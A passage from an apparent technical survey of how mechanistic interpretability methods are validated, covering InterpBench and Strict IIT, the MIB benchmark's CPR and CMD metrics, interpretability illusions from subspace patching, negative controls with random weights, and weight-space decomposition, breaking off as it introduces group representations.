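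This often produced short, readable programs when the transformer also worked on inputs longer than those in its training data. These included programs that count brackets and programs that copy text as induction heads do. It failed on transformers that could not handle longer inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that those models use more entangled mechanisms. That may be right, but the assumption about layer normalisation also tends to hold for the models that handle longer inputs, so some of the failures could come from the method. RASP programs are a realistic answer key for some small models trained on formal tasks, but there is much less reason to think so for language models.

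### Training a network to follow a circuit

Researchers can choose a circuit and train an ordinary network to implement it, instead of writing the weights by hand. Geiger and colleagues introduced interchange intervention training (IIT) for this purpose in 2022. The researcher assigns each variable of a high-level program to components of the network, then applies the same interchange intervention to the program and the network and penalises any difference in their outputs.

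Suppose we assign is_x to the first MLP. On "x a c x", the correct final output is 1/2. If we replace is_x with its values on "x x a x", the program outputs 3/4 at the last position. The training therefore pushes the network to output 3/4 too when the first MLP's activations come from "x x a x" and everything else comes from "x a c x". In general, the loss is

Σ over pairs (b, s) of Loss( IntInv(M_H, b, s, V_H), IntInv(M_L, b, s, Π(V_H)) )

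where M_H is the program, M_L is the network, V_H is a variable of the program, and Π(V_H) is the set of components assigned to it. IntInv is the output on the base input b when the variable or components take the values they have on the source input s.

This loss never intervenes on components outside the circuit, so it can miss components that affect the output but are not in the answer key. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a network that is meant to compute 3x + 2. The assigned component could compute this correctly while one outside component adds x and another subtracts it. The extra terms cancel, so every swap on the assigned component gives the right answer. But when x is 1, giving only the component that adds x its value for x = 4 changes the output from 5 to 8.

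Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second term, the strictness loss, and called the result Strict IIT:

Σ over pairs (b, s) of Loss( y_b, IntInv(M_L, b, s, V_L) )

Here V_L is a component outside the circuit and y_b is the correct output for b. The loss penalizes the network whenever swapping an outside component changes the answer. A third term rewards correct outputs when there is no intervention.

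InterpBench, the benchmark Gupta and colleagues built this way, has 86 small transformers, 85 of which follow RASP programs. Of those programs, 59 come from TracrBench, which *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes as a set of 121 programs that GPT-4 generated. The remaining model follows a simplified IOI circuit with a duplicate token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover head. The published evaluation mainly covers the first 16 RASP models. Gupta and colleagues trained these until two conditions held on validation data: every swap on a circuit component had the effect the program predicts, and no swap on a component outside the circuit changed the answer.

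In a separate test, swapping any single outside component in these models changed at most 9% of outputs, and usually none. In models trained with plain IIT, many outside components had large effects. The strictness loss therefore largely prevents outside components from affecting the output, at least when they are swapped one at a time.

In a harder test, Gupta and colleagues replaced all the outside components with their averages at once, and the results were worse. Accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. For the model that computes the fraction of x's, none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original, only 29% stayed within 0.1, and about 84% stayed within 0.25. An error of 0.25 is large for an answer that always lies between 0 and 1.

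Gupta and colleagues point out that ablating many components together can push any network into unfamiliar states, and that tasks with numerical outputs are sensitive to small shifts. These effects could explain the result. But the strictness loss for these 16 models swapped only one outside component at a time, so several of them might still matter together. The outside components could also act as backups, as some heads do in the IOI task. When Gupta and colleagues later added 69 models, they changed the loss to swap a random half of the outside components together, to discourage such backups.

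InterpBench's known circuits are also coarse, because training constrained whole attention heads but not the matrices inside them. What a head does may depend on its query-key matrix, its output-value matrix or both. In the IOI model, each part of the circuit corresponds to an entire layer. InterpBench can therefore test whether a method finds the right head, but not whether an invariant of that head's query-key matrix explains what the head does. Compiled models are better for testing that, despite their strange weights.

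Gupta and colleagues checked how realistic their models were by comparing them with transformers trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way. For the fraction-of-x's task, they measured the KL divergence between the distribution of weights in one MLP matrix and that of the ordinary model. This divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.16 for the Strict IIT model and 6.87 for the Tracr model.

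Gupta and colleagues also ran a circuit discovery method on all the models, ablated the parts it rejected at a range of thresholds, and recorded the models' accuracy. Across five tasks, the accuracies of the Strict IIT models had an average correlation of 0.80 with those of the ordinary models, compared with 0.57 for Tracr. Plain IIT reached 0.86, but they consider the gap between the two versions of IIT too small to support any claims.

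These checks show that the trained models resemble ordinary ones in the size of their weights and in how they respond to one discovery method, but an ordinary model might still solve the task with a different mechanism.

### Circuits that people found

The most realistic reference circuits are ones that researchers found in models that weren't built for testing interpretability methods. Before InterpBench, most evaluations of circuit discovery methods used circuits like the one for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. But these circuits are themselves interpretability results, so they can contain mistakes.

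Gupta and colleagues tested this key by resample-ablating each component on 10,000 IOI prompts. On average, this changed the model's answer 2.8% of the time for components in the circuit and 0.9% for those outside it, but some outside components had larger effects than some in the circuit. Ablating the first MLP, which Wang and colleagues didn't study, changed the answer 99.9% of the time. This MLP is outside the circuit in the usual answer key, so a discovery method that correctly identifies it as important loses points.

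A correct method can also score badly. Shi and colleagues removed about half of the edges from the Greater-Than circuit without much effect on its faithfulness, so a method that leaves those edges out may be right about the model but lose points for not matching the full circuit.

Zach Furman, in an online discussion with one of the people behind InterpBench, argued that every benchmark of this type faces a trade-off. Researchers who train a model realistically don't know whether it learned the algorithm they expected, but forcing it to learn a particular algorithm may make the training method or the algorithm unrealistic. Furman still thinks that testing interpretability on known answers is very valuable, and he doesn't consider the problem unsolvable. He concludes that researchers can't simply try to raise a score on InterpBench as they would on a benchmark of model capabilities, because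 a higher score may not mean a better method.

The evidence so far mostly supports him. Compressing the sorting program made it more realistic but made the key unreliable, and Strict IIT produced far more natural weights than Tracr but left some doubt about the components outside the circuit. The trade-off between realism and reliability varies, though. Adding the strictness loss to IIT made the key much more reliable, apparently with little loss of realism.

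### Scoring a circuit against the answer key

When the true circuit is known, we can treat circuit discovery as a classification problem in which the method labels each component as inside or outside the circuit. Precision is the share of components labeled inside that are actually in the circuit. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of the circuit's components that the method labels inside. The false positive rate is the share of components outside the circuit that the method labels inside.

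For example, GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and 26 of them are in the IOI circuit. If a method selects 20 heads and 13 of them are in the circuit, its precision is 13/20, or 65%, and its recall is 13/26, or 50%. Its false positive rate is 7/118, or about 6%.

We also need to know how well a random guess would do. If we name 26 heads at random, each has a 26/144 chance of being in the circuit, so the expected number of hits is

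26 × 26/144 ≈ 4.7

which gives a precision and recall of 18%. The standard deviation is about 1.8, so a method that got seven hits could easily have been lucky. Precision and recall also have to be read together, because naming all 144 heads gives perfect recall with a precision of 18%. Plain accuracy is no help here. A method that names no heads at all classifies 118 of the 144 correctly, an accuracy of 82%.

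Most discovery methods give every component a score, and the researcher chooses a cut-off. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids that choice. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen circuit component scores higher than a randomly chosen component outside the circuit, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5, however large the circuit is.

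A method can have a high AUROC but poor precision when the circuit is a small part of the network, as it usually is when researchers count edges. Suppose a network has 10,000 edges, 100 of which belong to the circuit. At a cut-off with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the method selects 90 correct edges and 495 wrong ones. Its precision is 15%, which is far better than the 1% expected by chance, but most of the proposed circuit is wrong.

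The source of the answer key matters as much as the measure. *IBCircuit* (2026) reports true and false positive rates for a new discovery method on the human-found IOI and Greater-Than circuits. The method clearly beat its competitors on IOI, but on Greater-Than it did worse than ACDC, an older method. The paper suggests that Greater-Than is harder to learn because many different outputs are correct. The many dispensable edges in the Greater-Than key could also explain the result, and comparing circuits with that key can't show which explanation is right.

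### How discovery methods did on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods by their AUROC on edges:

- ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) goes backwards through the network from the output and removes each edge whose ablation makes little difference.
- Subnetwork probing learns a mask that switches components off, with a penalty for keeping too many. They used one version that masks nodes and another that masks edges.
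- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every edge at once, which is much faster than patching them one by one.
- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) smooths those gradients to get better estimates.

ACDC did best overall. The effect size below is the probability that ACDC's AUROC on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's, so 0.5 would mean no difference.

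| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork probing (nodes) | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Subnetwork probing (edges) | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |

The first two differences are large. Gupta and colleagues also describe ACDC as significantly better than edge-level probing, but the effect is smaller than what they classify as small, and a p-value of 0.028 is weak evidence when it comes from one of ten pairwise comparisons. ACDC, EAP-IG and edge-level probing seem to have done about equally well.

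In an earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits found by humans, ACDC and subnetwork probing performed about equally well. The larger set of known circuits revealed a difference between ACDC and node-level probing.

But this difference might not hold in ordinary models. Gupta and colleagues investigated why gradient-based methods did poorly and found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores. If so, EAP may have failed because of how the models were made. This also weakens their claim that InterpBench is a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on these models will also fail to give faithful results on large language models. The similar weight distributions did not reveal the unusually small gradients, so a realism check needs to examine the properties that the tested method uses.

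### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to compare methods on models people actually use. It covers GPT-2 small and three larger models, up to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the circuit track scores methods on faithfulness instead.

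A method submits circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network. MIB computes the faithfulness f of each one, using the formula from the last section and activations from a second prompt, and combines the results into two scores. As *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) writes them,

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

where C_k is the circuit that contains a proportion k of the edges and k runs from 0 to 1. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better when it is higher, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is better when it is lower, with 0 as the ideal. In practice, MIB approximates both areas from the nine sizes.

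If a circuit matches the model exactly at every size, CPR is 1 and CMD is 0. If its logit-difference score is twice the model's at every size and the baseline is zero, CPR is 2 and CMD is 1. CPR is therefore higher for circuits that do the task better than the model, although outperforming the model is a fault in an explanation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) recommends CPR for finding components that help performance and CMD for explaining the model's full algorithm.

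CMD also has a weakness. It averages over the proportion of edges, so very small circuits barely affect the score. If a method's circuits reproduced none of the model's behavior below 3% of the edges and matched it perfectly above that, the method would have a CMD of about 0.03, an excellent score. But someone who wants a readable explanation would look for a circuit with fewer than 3% of the edges.

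On MIB's circuit track, Mueller and colleagues found that mask-learning methods and attribution methods such as EAP-IG did better than the others. The other track tests whether a method can find a causal variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Each submission consists of a location in the network and a way to translate the activations there into features. MIB then changes the feature and checks whether the output changes as it should if the feature represents the variable.

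Supervised methods, which learn from examples where the researcher specifies the variable, did best on this track. Sparse autoencoders, a popular method that learns features without being given a variable, did no better than the plain dimensions of the activation vectors. In the shared task that Arad and colleagues describe, one team improved on the track's earlier results with low-dimensional and non-linear translations.

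The shared task also attracted eight new methods from three teams on the circuit track, and none won overall. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods and got the strongest CPR results overall, including 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team kept edges whose effects were consistent across samples and chose the circuit by optimisation. Its CMD scores were especially good, but on the multiple-choice task in Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, much worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. A third method had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 on the same task in a Qwen model, not far from the 0.72 for random scores.

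The second team's paper, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), shows how much the choice of metric affects the result. The team built its circuits differently for the two scores. For CPR, it favoured edges that consistently help performance, because edges that hurt performance lower the score. But a faithful circuit should include those edges too if the full model uses them.

Later papers still use both metrics. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that the attribution method RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama-3.1 and the second best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), which traces circuits geometrically, scored comparably to EAP and EAP-IG. This suggests that geometry can help locate a circuit, though the scores don't measure whether geometry explains what the circuit does.

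*Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) found that most of the lead that MAttr, a recent method, has on MIB's CPR metric comes from faithfulness above 1. Without any tuning, the paper's own method was ahead of MAttr on CMD and behind on CPR. There is a conflict of interest, since the paper proposes a competing method, but the objection that CPR rewards faithfulness above 1 follows from the metric's definition.

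MIB also includes one network with an answer key, the InterpBench model for IOI, on which it can score methods by AUROC. This allows a comparison between finding a known circuit and matching a model's behaviour. The results that Arad and colleagues list for some of the standard methods are:

| Method | AUROC, InterpBench model (higher is better) | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
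| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, patching from a second prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

EAP with mean ablation has by far the worst CMD of the four methods but the second-best AUROC. EAP-IG on inputs has a nearly perfect CMD but the lowest AUROC. The two scores come from different networks, only one of which has a known circuit, and the differences in AUROC are modest. Still, there is no sign here that the methods with the best CMD are also the best at finding the right circuit.

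## Why an explanation can pass and still be wrong

An explanation can pass all the tests described so far without matching the computation the network performs. Several explanations may pass equally well, or the test may produce the effect that seems to confirm the explanation. A simplified copy of the network may reach the right outputs through a different computation. Some methods report structure even in networks that have learned nothing. These problems need different controls.

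### Many explanations fit the same network

We can count the explanations that fit a network by listing them all, but only if the network is tiny. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does this for a small network that computes XOR.

They followed two common strategies. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts do. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 possible interpretations each, or about 45,500 circuit-interpretation pairs. The second is to start from an algorithm and search for the places in the network that implement it. For two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect mappings, even counting only minimal ones.

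Wider networks had more explanations, and part of a network trained on handwritten digits contained 3,209 circuits. Many of these explanations may differ only in minor ways, so the number of substantially different ones is probably smaller. But if two algorithms both map perfectly onto a network, we can't use interventions to determine which one it runs.

Testing the circuits on more inputs doesn't necessarily single one out. In a replication on an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, one of the best circuits stayed closer to the full network when the inputs were noisy, while another did better on inputs far outside the training range.

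This is an argument for looking at invariants. If all 85 circuits shared a property, we could attribute it to the network without choosing one circuit.

### When two models seem to share a circuit

The choice of circuit also affects comparisons between models. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next command in short proofs written in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. Some proofs need one rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, while others combine rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r". The rules stay fixed while the names and irrelevant facts vary, so differences between circuits can't come from changes in the task.

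Sheng and Fu compared circuits from an ordinary dense model and a model with 75% of its weights forced to zero. The overlap between groups of connections was low, sometimes close to a random baseline, but the overlap between the ten highest-scoring attention heads was much higher. However, some heads had equal scores, and a fixed rule determined which were included. When ties were broken randomly instead, the overlap between heads fell sharply.

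Suppose all 128 heads in a layer have the same score. A rule that always takes the first ten would select the same ten positions in both models, an apparent overlap of 100%. Two random selections of ten would share about 0.8 heads on average (10 × 10/128). The order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary, so an overlap that depends on it is not evidence about the mechanism.

One finding was less fragile. In a sparse model, Sheng and Fu ablated the components that appeared in the circuits for combined proofs but not in those for the corresponding single-rule proofs. Accuracy fell on the combined proofs but was mostly preserved on the single-rule proofs.

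### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

When several circuits fit, researchers usually choose the one with the best faithfulness score. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this selects the better circuit. They took 14 reference circuits, four from earlier studies of language models and ten from InterpBench, and replaced some of each circuit's components with an equal number from outside it, so each altered circuit was the same size as the original.

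They measured each circuit in two ways. The faithfulness score was

F(S) = −(average of KL(model ‖ circuit S) over the validation prompts)

where KL is the divergence between the two output distributions. The second measure, Q, was in most tasks the share of new prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. Q always used resample ablation, while F used resample, mean or zero ablation. A pair is misranked if F prefers the circuit with the lower Q. These are the misranking rates for pairs of altered circuits:

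| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

With zero ablation on Greater-Than, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in more than half of the pairs, and in those pairs the worse circuit's Q was 25.5 percentage points lower on average. Even with resample ablation, F also misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs of circuits that automatic discovery methods, including ACDC and EAP-IG, found for the same four tasks.

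These results are weaker evidence about mechanisms than the paper's title suggests. Q, too, compares outputs under ablation, so a circuit with a higher Q could still be the wrong mechanism. Q also always uses resample ablation, so some of the misranking under mean and zero ablation may just reflect disagreement between types of ablation.

The InterpBench models provide better evidence because their mechanisms are known. In one of them, F with zero ablation misranked 71.7% of the pairs that contained the true circuit, with an average loss in Q of 61 points. With resample ablation, F misranked 1.1% of the same pairs, and the losses were negligible.

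Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings partly to what they call context distortion. Ablating the rest of the network gives the circuit's components unusual inputs, so a circuit can score well because it copes with them. When they restored some of the original signals, 96 of 100 misrankings reversed. But they had selected both the cases and the signals, so this shows that context distortion can cause misranking but not how often it does.

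### When a patch creates the effect

Networks seem to spread many variables over a large number of neurons, so researchers often look for a variable along a direction in activation space. To patch along a direction v of length one, they replace only the part of the activation that lies along v:

h_patched = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

where h_B is the activation in the current run and h_A is the activation on another input. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed, uses training to find the direction whose patch best produces a chosen change in the output.

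Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed along a direction that has no role in the normal computation. Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden values and then back into x:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x

The first hidden value changes with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second is always 0, but it would affect the output if it changed, so it is dormant. Only the third, h3, transmits information from the input to the output.

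Suppose we patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve h3. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched h3. The patch uses the variation in h1 to switch on h2, which never happens when the network runs normally.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. In this model, the S-inhibition heads send a position signal to the name mover heads. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in this MLP, and another in the residual stream after layer 8, that would make the model behave as if the names were swapped.

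| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

If the MLP carried the signal, patching all of it should have had a large effect, but doing so only slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the MLP direction's effect also depended on its disconnected part, which can't affect anything downstream. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations are disconnected, and DAS has many such directions to combine with a dormant one. The residual stream direction passed both checks.

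Makelov and colleagues also found similar directions outside IOI, for facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They showed that ROME, which edits a fact by changing one MLP matrix, has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, almost none of the effect remained. This may explain why ROME can change a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

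### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that h3, the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept in the toy network, also has a disconnected part. Removing that part leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so the test rejects the correct direction.

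This figure depends on a detail of the calculation. Removing the disconnected part makes the vector shorter, and Wu and colleagues patch with the shortened vector. But the patching formula assumes a vector of length one. If we rescale what is left of h3, we get (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along that direction preserves the entire effect. (A footnote in the reply claims that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic shows the opposite.)

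Rescaling doesn't make the test more useful, because the illusory direction then keeps its entire effect too. Without rescaling, it keeps 40%, more than h3 does. Neither version of the test accepts h3 while rejecting the illusory direction, because the toy network has only one output, so the remaining part of every direction points the same way. The test is more informative for an MLP with 768 outputs.

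Wu and colleagues also suggest a different reading of the toy network. With w1 = (1, 0, 1) for the weights into the hidden layer and w2 = (0, 2, 1) for the weights out of it, patching from x′ into x along v changes the output by

(x′ − x)(v · w1)(v · w2)

The product of the last two factors is 1 for both h3 and the illusory direction, and −1 for (1, −1, 0)/√2, which is perpendicular to both. We can therefore say that the network computes x + x − x, where the third term cancels one of the two copies of the signal.

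Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a rotation of the hidden layer can make the illusory direction take the place of h3 without changing the outputs, so which direction counts as real isn't invariant under rotation. They argue that this reasoning doesn't apply to the GPT-2 result, because the rotation would have to mix activations from an MLP and the residual stream, which are separate components of the model.

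The other disagreement is about the size of the effect. Wu and colleagues think that flipping only 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, since their own mappings are often around 85% accurate. Makelov and colleagues respond that three components that each shift the logit difference by half would together reliably change the answer. Wu and colleagues are right that the MLP direction is weak evidence for an explanation, but someone who saw only the 46.7% figure might still conclude that the MLP carries the signal.

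Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole component doesn't always show whether to accept the direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the residual stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues accept, also has a larger effect than the whole residual stream. Looking for unusually large changes in the activation wouldn't help either, because patching one direction never changes the activation more than patching the whole component does.

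### When the map does the computation

DAS uses linear maps to translate between activations and the variables of an algorithm, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some map aligns the two perfectly.

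A wrong explanation can pass, roughly because the map between the network's hidden states and the algorithm's variables can do the computation itself. Suppose the hidden state is different for every input. A sufficiently flexible map can then recover the input from the hidden state and compute any variable in the algorithm. After an intervention changes the variable, the map can choose a new hidden state that the later layers will turn into the required output, so the network appears to implement the algorithm.

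Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with language models that had random weights. Their maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the IOI task, although these models can't do the task. They also found perfect maps for the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do it either. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so a map's complexity may be informative even when its accuracy isn't.

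The theorem does not apply if researchers allow only linear maps. But then a poor score is ambiguous, because the network could lack the variable or store it nonlinearly, as networks seem to do with some concepts. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. In practice, researchers can fit the same class of maps to a random network and count only the amount by which the original network's score exceeds the random network's.

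### When a replacement takes another route

Researchers sometimes train a more readable model to reproduce the output of part of a network, and then explain that model instead. A transcoder, for example, replaces an MLP with a large set of features, only a few of which are active on any input.

In 2025, Chris Olah and colleagues at Anthropic published a toy model of how an explanation can pass and still be wrong. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in its input separately. When one particular input is very common in the training data, a transcoder trained to imitate the network learns a feature for that input instead of reproducing the separate computations.

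A simplified version shows why this can happen. Suppose there are three inputs, none of them ever negative, and the original network copies each one with its own neuron:

y_i = ReLU(x_i)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In most of the training data, only one input is above zero, with a value of at most 1, but the input (1, 1, 1) is also common. A replacement could use four features:

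f1 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − x3)
f2 = ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3)
f3 = ReLU(x3 − x1 − x2)
f4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2)

The features f1, f2 and f3 each write to their own output, and f4 writes to all three. This replacement matches the original's outputs exactly on all the training data. On (1, 1, 1) it activates only f4, while the original activates three neurons, so training that rewards few active features favours the replacement.

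Held-out examples of the same kind would not reveal the difference, but the new combination (1, 1, 0) would. The original network outputs (1, 1, 0), while the replacement outputs (0, 0, 0). A small change to the input also reveals the difference. If we change (1, 1, 1) to (1.1, 1, 1), only the first output of the original changes, but all three outputs of the replacement rise to 1.1. Researchers can therefore compare both the models' outputs and how those outputs respond to small changes in the input.

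### Structure in untrained networks

A negative control is a case in which a sound method should find nothing. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues used untrained networks to test methods that highlight the pixels responsible for an image classifier's decision. According to Makelov and colleagues' summary, a popular class of these methods was not sensitive to whether the network had been trained. The highlighted pixels could therefore look convincing without reflecting anything the network had learned.

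In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar control on sparse autoencoders. A language model described what each feature responds to, and an automatic score measured how well the description predicted when the feature was active. The scores were similar for features from trained transformers and from transformers with random weights.

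Features found in a random network can be real, because the network still passes on information about its input. Even an untrained transformer can contain a feature that responds to a particular word. But a high score doesn't show that a network learned the feature or uses it. The same applies to invariants, because every matrix has eigenvalues and singular values, trained or not.

As a check on the patching results, Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices. They still found a direction among its activations with a stronger effect than the one in the table. This is good evidence that the patch didn't depend on anything the MLP had learned.

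### Controls for each failure

Each control helps with some of these failures and misses others.

| Control | What it can detect | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights | Results that come from the method or the input data | A wrong account of something the network did learn |
| Random subspaces of equal size | Effects that any subspace of that size would have | A subspace that does well only because activations vary a lot within it |
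| Principal components | Results that come from the largest variations in the activations | A dormant direction that an optimiser has found |
| Repeated seeds | Results that depend on the random starting point | A mistake that every run makes |
| Held-out inputs | Explanations that fit only the examples used to find them | Mechanisms that differ only on other kinds of input |

A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains on average k/d of the squared length of a fixed vector. Makelov and colleagues used this as a chance baseline for their residual stream direction. The name mover heads read from 192 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so a random direction would have about a quarter of its squared length, or half of its length, in that subspace, compared with 91% of the length for their direction.

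Random subspaces can be too weak a baseline. Suppose ten directions contain 95% of the variance in a model's activations. A random ten-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space would contain only about 1.3% of the variance, so almost any sensible method would do better. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance without using information about the task, is a stronger baseline. If the first ten principal components preserve 90% of the behaviour and a learned subspace preserves 91%, the learned subspace has added very little.

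A control should also repeat the whole search. DAS chooses its direction from a vast number of candidates, so comparing it with one random direction is unfair. A better control runs DAS again on a network with random weights and compares the best directions from the two searches.

Running a method on one network with different random seeds tests whether the method gives a stable answer. A stable answer is not evidence that the same mechanism would appear if the network were trained again. To test an invariant that is supposed to hold across models, researchers need to train the network several times with different seeds and check whether the mechanism recurs.

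Testing on held-out inputs can expose a wrong explanation only if those inputs differ from the original ones in a way that makes the explanation fail. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on sentences with new names, objects and templates, and it still worked. The dormant pathway responded to name position in general, so testing on new sentences of the same type couldn't reveal the problem.

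### Checking a decomposition without an answer key

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, applied some of these checks to language models whose true mechanisms nobody knows. Their method, targeted parameter decomposition, splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_i U_i V_i^T + Δ

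Each subcomponent U_i V_i^T reads from one direction, V_i, and writes to another, U_i. The researcher chooses some target inputs, and training looks for a small set of subcomponents that reproduces the model's outputs on them. The remainder, Δ, contains everything the model needs only for other inputs. During training, an optimiser also searches for the most damaging way to turn down Δ and the inactive subcomponents, so that the explanation can't depend on them.

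Full decomposition of a toy model identifies 100 mechanisms, one for each input feature. The method found exactly the three that process the chosen features. Vigouroux and Sharkey then applied it to a language model with four transformer blocks, using only two target prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd".

The decomposition was run from two random starting points, and each subcomponent was matched with the most similar one from the other run. The matches were much closer than those with an untrained decomposition, which served as the random baseline. The directions the subcomponents read from agreed especially well, but the directions they write to agreed less well in the query and key matrices.

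They also decomposed the model for each prompt separately. If the method is consistent, decomposing the model for both prompts together should give roughly the union of the two separate sets of subcomponents. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 69 had a strong match: 18 only in the numpy decomposition, 19 only in the pandas one, and 32 in both.

Two runs can disagree without either being wrong. Queries and keys can rotate together without changing the attention scores, and Vigouroux and Sharkey suspect that this kind of drift explains the weaker agreement for queries and keys. Comparing the query-key products would remove that ambiguity. A mechanism that needs several subcomponents also has no unique decomposition. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix can be split into two subcomponents along any pair of perpendicular axes, and only their sum is invariant.

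Two runs can also agree and both be wrong. They have the same training objective, so they can make the same mistake. One likely mistake is to leave out backup mechanisms, because the objective rewards using as few subcomponents as possible. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested for this by training a toy model in which either of two attention layers could do a copying task alone. The decomposition missed many of the redundant subcomponents. They also found preliminary signs of the same problem when they decomposed a language model's processing of CSS, the code that controls how web pages look.

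The best evidence for Vigouroux and Sharkey's numpy and pandas explanation is an intervention on a larger model with 12 blocks. They chose two pairs of subcomponents, each with one specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, and swapped the directions that the two members of each pair write to. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The training objective never rewarded success at this kind of rewiring. They chose the pairs in advance and tried no others, but they note that short memorised phrases are an easy case.

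## Group representations as an explanation of learned arithmetic

The most thoroughly tested algebraic explanation is that small networks do arithmetic using group representations. Two teams examined networks of the same design, trained on the same task, but described different algorithms. A third team argued that both descriptions were incomplete and used proofs to compare its own account with an earlier one.

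### Groups and irreducible representations

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into another element of the set. The rule has to be associative, one element (the identity) has to leave every element unchanged when combined with it, and every element needs an inverse that undoes it. For example, the numbers 0 to 4 form a group under addition modulo 5, where we keep only the remainder after dividing by 5, so 3 + 4 = 2. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group, called S5. Combining two elements of S5 means doing one rearrangement after the other, and the order can change the result.

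A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every element g so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

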